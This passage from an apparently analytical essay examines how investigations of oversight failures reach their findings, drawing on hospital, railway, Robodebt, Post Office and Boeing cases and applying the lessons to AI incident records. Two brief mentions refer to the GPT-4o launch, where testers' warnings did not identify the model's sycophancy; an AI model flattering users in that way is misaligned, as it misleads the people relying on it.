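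They also did not discuss how people and the monitor worked together. The regulator concluded that the device had functioned without fault, and that there was no alarm because nobody had marked the pacemaker in its settings. A monitor that can miss an emergency because a hurried nurse skipped a setting is an obvious candidate for an interface defect. The accident authority noted that the Swedish manual ran to 366 pages and that the unit had 17 reported events involving heart monitoring between 2006 and 2012. Some of these may have come after the death, so they may not all have been missed warnings. The authority still treated the problem mainly as a matter of managing and controlling staff. Anyone coding the three reports would have to mark the interface as *not examined* in each.

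Three investigations that agree may not be independent evidence. Wrigstad and colleagues point out that the authorities that investigate after a hospital always use the hospital's own report as a main source. Their criticism has a similar weakness to the reports, however, because they favour a school of safety research that studies whole systems and how staff adapt to pressure, and they searched the reports for the questions this school would have asked.

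Safety researchers call the general problem "what you look for is what you find". *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators and argued that the causes found in an investigation reflect the manual's assumptions about how accidents happen. All eight manuals used broadly the same kind of model, so comparing them could not show whether a different model would produce different findings. The manuals did generally include organisational factors, so they alone can't explain why an investigator would neglect the organisation.

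In *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, Cedergren and Petersen (2011) classified every sentence that described a cause in 35 railway accident reports from three Scandinavian investigation boards. Depending on the board, 68 to 78 per cent of these sentences concerned equipment, physical processes or the actions of staff, 19 to 27 per cent concerned company management, and 3 to 5 per cent concerned regulators and government.

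Two of the Scandinavian boards consistently used a formal investigation method and the third used none, yet the proportions were similar. Cedergren and Petersen concluded that the method made little difference and thought the investigators' backgrounds mattered more, since most had been train drivers, maintenance staff, traffic controllers or similar. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from interviews with two people at each board, and no board had investigators with very different backgrounds for comparison. Railway accidents may also in fact have more technical causes than organisational ones.

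The equipment and staff category would include a broken wheel and a driver who ignored a rule as well as a misleading signal display, so its high figure is not evidence that investigators favour interface defects. About three-quarters of the causes described a departure from what was expected, such as a malfunction or a breach of procedure. An investigator who looks for departures can easily miss a display that worked as its designer intended but still misled people.

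Public inquiries may instead lean towards organisational causes. The Post Office inquiry's evidence files include Reason's *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), which traces disasters to failures "committed long before an emergency state could be recognized". Its inclusion doesn't show that the inquiry adopted Reason's approach, but an inquiry that did would look for old management decisions. Readers often can't tell which accident model shaped a report. According to an article published by IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, investigators' models are rarely visible or explicitly recognised.

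### Where an investigation stops

Any answer to "why did this happen?" can prompt another "why?", so investigators have to stop somewhere. Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that identifying the causes of an accident afterwards depends on a practical rule for ending the analysis. Cedergren and Petersen describe three such rules from his work. Investigators stop when they run out of information, when they reach a familiar kind of fault that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they find something they can fix.

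The point at which investigators stop searching affects which causes they find. If they stop when the information runs out, they will favour whichever cause left the most records. If they stop at a familiar fault, it will often be an operator's mistake. If they stop when they find a remedy, they will favour causes that can be fixed with retraining, checklists or simple interface changes, because an agency can separate two items on a menu much sooner than it can change how its managers treat complaints.

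The best evidence for this last tendency comes from *What you find is not always what you fix*, an interview study of 22 Swedish accident investigators in different fields. It reports that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning those with a practical remedy available at the time. The study relied on investigators' descriptions of their work, so it can't show how many organisational causes they left out. It also found that the pressures on investigators were more like the factors behind organisational accidents than like errors in reasoning. Teaching investigators about bias may therefore help less than giving them more time and a wider remit.

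Legal limits on who can receive an investigator's recommendations can make them focus on different problems from the causes in the report. The Swedish accident authority may address recommendations only to regulators. After the patient's death, it recommended that the health regulator ensure the hospital adopted and followed a safety management system, although all the causes it had identified were in the ward or in the transfer between units. Counting its recommendations would therefore make the incident look more organisational than counting the causes.

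### Which records survive

Organisations often keep the emails, minutes and legal advice behind managers' decisions for years, but they usually have no record of what a user saw on a screen. The Robodebt commission had officials' papers from 2014 but no recording of recipients using the online screens. Inquiries that rely on documents will therefore tend to find more failures to escalate problems, more governance breakdowns and fewer interface defects.

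The Swedish hospital case shows how much a technical record can add. About six months after the death, staff told the accident authority that they had not detected any alarms from the patient, but the manufacturer's files showed that someone had silenced four "red alarms" from the control centre. Without those files, the investigators might have concluded that the monitor had never sounded. The files did not explain why anyone silenced the alarms, what the screen displayed then, or how many false alarms the staff had dealt with that night.

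Some organisational failures also leave no written record. A nurse who mentions a problem to her manager in a corridor has raised a warning, but a search of the hospital's email will not find it. If the manager then does nothing, an investigator may record that nobody noticed the problem.

These cases show that a finding can depend on which evidence survives, but not how often this happens. Accident boards with camera and recorder data may well overstate the role of operators' actions relative to management decisions.

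AI developers could preserve both kinds of evidence. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of users' interactions, agents' actions and changes to their permissions, along with organisational records such as safeguards, approvals and escalation routes. Their discussion does not cover keeping a copy of what was on a human supervisor's screen. They warn that logging users' data threatens privacy, even when a company tries to anonymise it. Recording a supervisor's screen would raise the same problem whenever it displayed a patient's file or a private conversation.

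### Harm that never happened

When a warning works, there is usually no incident to investigate. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that staff raise 200 warnings about serious faults. Managers act on 190 and prevent any harm, but they ignore the other ten, and each of those faults leads to an incident. All ten incident reports will describe an ignored warning. Someone who read only those reports would conclude that the organisation always ignores its staff, even though managers acted on 95 per cent of the warnings.

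The same problem affects interfaces, though less one-sidedly. If a confusing screen misleads 100 users and colleagues correct 98 of them, only two cases become incidents. Both will involve an interface defect and a mistake that nobody corrected. Incidents are by definition the cases in which every safeguard failed, so the records make late safeguards, such as a supervisor's check or a manager's decision, look weaker than they are. This biases the comparison towards missing escalation and governance breakdown over interface defects.

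Near-miss reports would help correct this distortion. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries collect them systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. These reports are also incomplete, because someone has to notice the danger and feel safe describing it.

### Whether two coders agree

Someone still has to classify even a perfect record. Cedergren and Petersen asked a second person with no previous involvement to code about a third of their railway reports. The two coders agreed on 80 per cent of the sentences that counted as causes. For those sentences, they chose the same level (equipment and staff, management, or government) 96 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

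The alpha of 0.95 is high, but it covers only the choice between three broad levels. Deciding whether a sentence described a cause at all was harder. Gao and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.71 when sorting AI incidents into eight categories, some of which overlap, such as malicious and irresponsible use. The difference between the two results may reflect the number of categories, the quality of the source material or both.

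No second coder has tested the four failure types in this way. Missing escalation and governance breakdown would probably cause the most disagreement. Coders could easily disagree about the GPT-4o launch, for example, because the testers' warning was vague.

Random coding mistakes make common causes look rarer and rare causes look more common. Suppose a coder misses a condition in 10 per cent of the cases that have it, and wrongly reports it in 10 per cent of those that don't. A true share of 90 per cent would appear as 82 per cent, and a true share of 20 per cent would appear as 26 per cent. In the invented example, this would make interface defects look more common relative to organisational failures.

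Coders also have to agree on what counts as one incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Fujitsu found 112 duplicate cash deliveries like the one at Dalmellington. A database could record these as one faulty screen or as 112 incidents, and recording 112 could make interface defects appear to dominate the Horizon affair. The policy of pursuing subpostmasters for shortfalls could likewise count as one failure or as hundreds of wrongful convictions.

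### What a single case can establish

A detailed case can show how harm came about even when the base rate is unknown. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated at a televised hearing how a rubber seal would fail in the cold. People could accept his point without a survey of successful launches. In Hawaii, one false alert was enough to show that officials needed a way to send an all-clear.

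Kroll and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning program that selected patients for extra care, using the past cost of their treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States had received less expensive care for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that this measure would introduce it. A hospital that understands this mistake can check its own software for it without knowing how common it is in other programs.

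Case studies are especially useful for conditions that exist everywhere. If every organisation had a governance gap, the risk ratio could not be calculated, because there would be no organisations without the gap for comparison. The gap might still be essential to the harm, just as oxygen is essential to a fire even though it is also present where nothing burns. Investigators could establish this only by tracing how one event led to the next.

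Kroll and colleagues use past disasters, including Challenger, Chernobyl and the Bhopal chemical leak, to argue that organisations usually knew about the hazards beforehand and failed to act. They also claim that the preconditions for disaster, such as constant rush work, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news", are common in the technology industry. If so, finding these conditions after an AI incident would do little to explain why it happened at that company and not at a competitor. The disasters can still show how such conditions lead to harm, but not how often they do, because known hazards that caused no harm are rarely written up.

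A warning written before the harm is less affected by hindsight because its author did not know the outcome. The Boeing engineer, for example, questioned the single sensor in 2015, almost three years before the first 737 MAX crash. But the investigators who chose the engineer's email from Boeing's files did know the outcome. To judge whether the recipients acted unreasonably, we would need to know how many similar questions they received and how many proved unfounded.

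Warnings made at the time are most convincing when they identify the actual fault, reach someone who can act, and would have justified action even if no harm had followed. The 2014 legal advice on Robodebt comes close to meeting all three. It questioned the averaging method itself, the substance of the advice reached ministers by early 2015, and a government should not raise debts unlawfully even if nobody is harmed. The GPT-4o testers' remarks are much weaker evidence because they did not identify sycophancy.

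Good case evidence supports specific claims, such as that a missing procedure prolonged a false alert, and it can justify a repair, but even a large collection of vivid cases doesn't support the claim that most oversight failures are organisational.

### Comparisons that would help

The most useful missing data would come from matched deployments without incidents. For each incident, researchers would find another organisation of similar size that used the same kind of system for the same purpose in the same year but had no known incident. They would look for all four types of failure at both organisations, using the same kinds of interviews, documents and interface tests.

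Most pairs would reveal little about a particular condition, because both organisations would have it or neither would. On the invented figures above, 30 of the 900 organisations without an incident (3.3 per cent) have an interface defect. In about 19 of every 100 pairs, only the organisation with the incident would have such a defect, and in about three, only the other one would, which is a clear difference. For governance gaps, the split would be about 14 to eight, which could easily arise by chance. A study of 100 pairs could therefore confirm the effect of interface defects and miss that of governance gaps, which account for twice as much harm. The researchers would need several hundred pairs to measure both.

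Hospitals would be a good place to start, because many use the same sepsis software but set different alert thresholds and have different rules about who responds. Researchers could compare units that missed treatable cases with similar units that did not. They would also need each unit's alert logs, including alerts that staff answered promptly, to see how often a warning led to action.

Access would be the main obstacle. An inquiry can demand documents after a scandal, but an organisation where nothing has gone wrong has little reason to let researchers search its emails. Regulators could make some access a condition of approving a system, and insurers could ask for it before offering cover. Matching is also imperfect, because an organisation with no known incident may have failed to notice one.

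Researchers could measure hindsight bias in the coding using existing case files. Half of a group of coders would read the full files, and the other half would read copies with everything that reveals the outcome removed. If the coders who knew about the harm reported missing escalation much more often, the difference would show how far the published counts need correcting.
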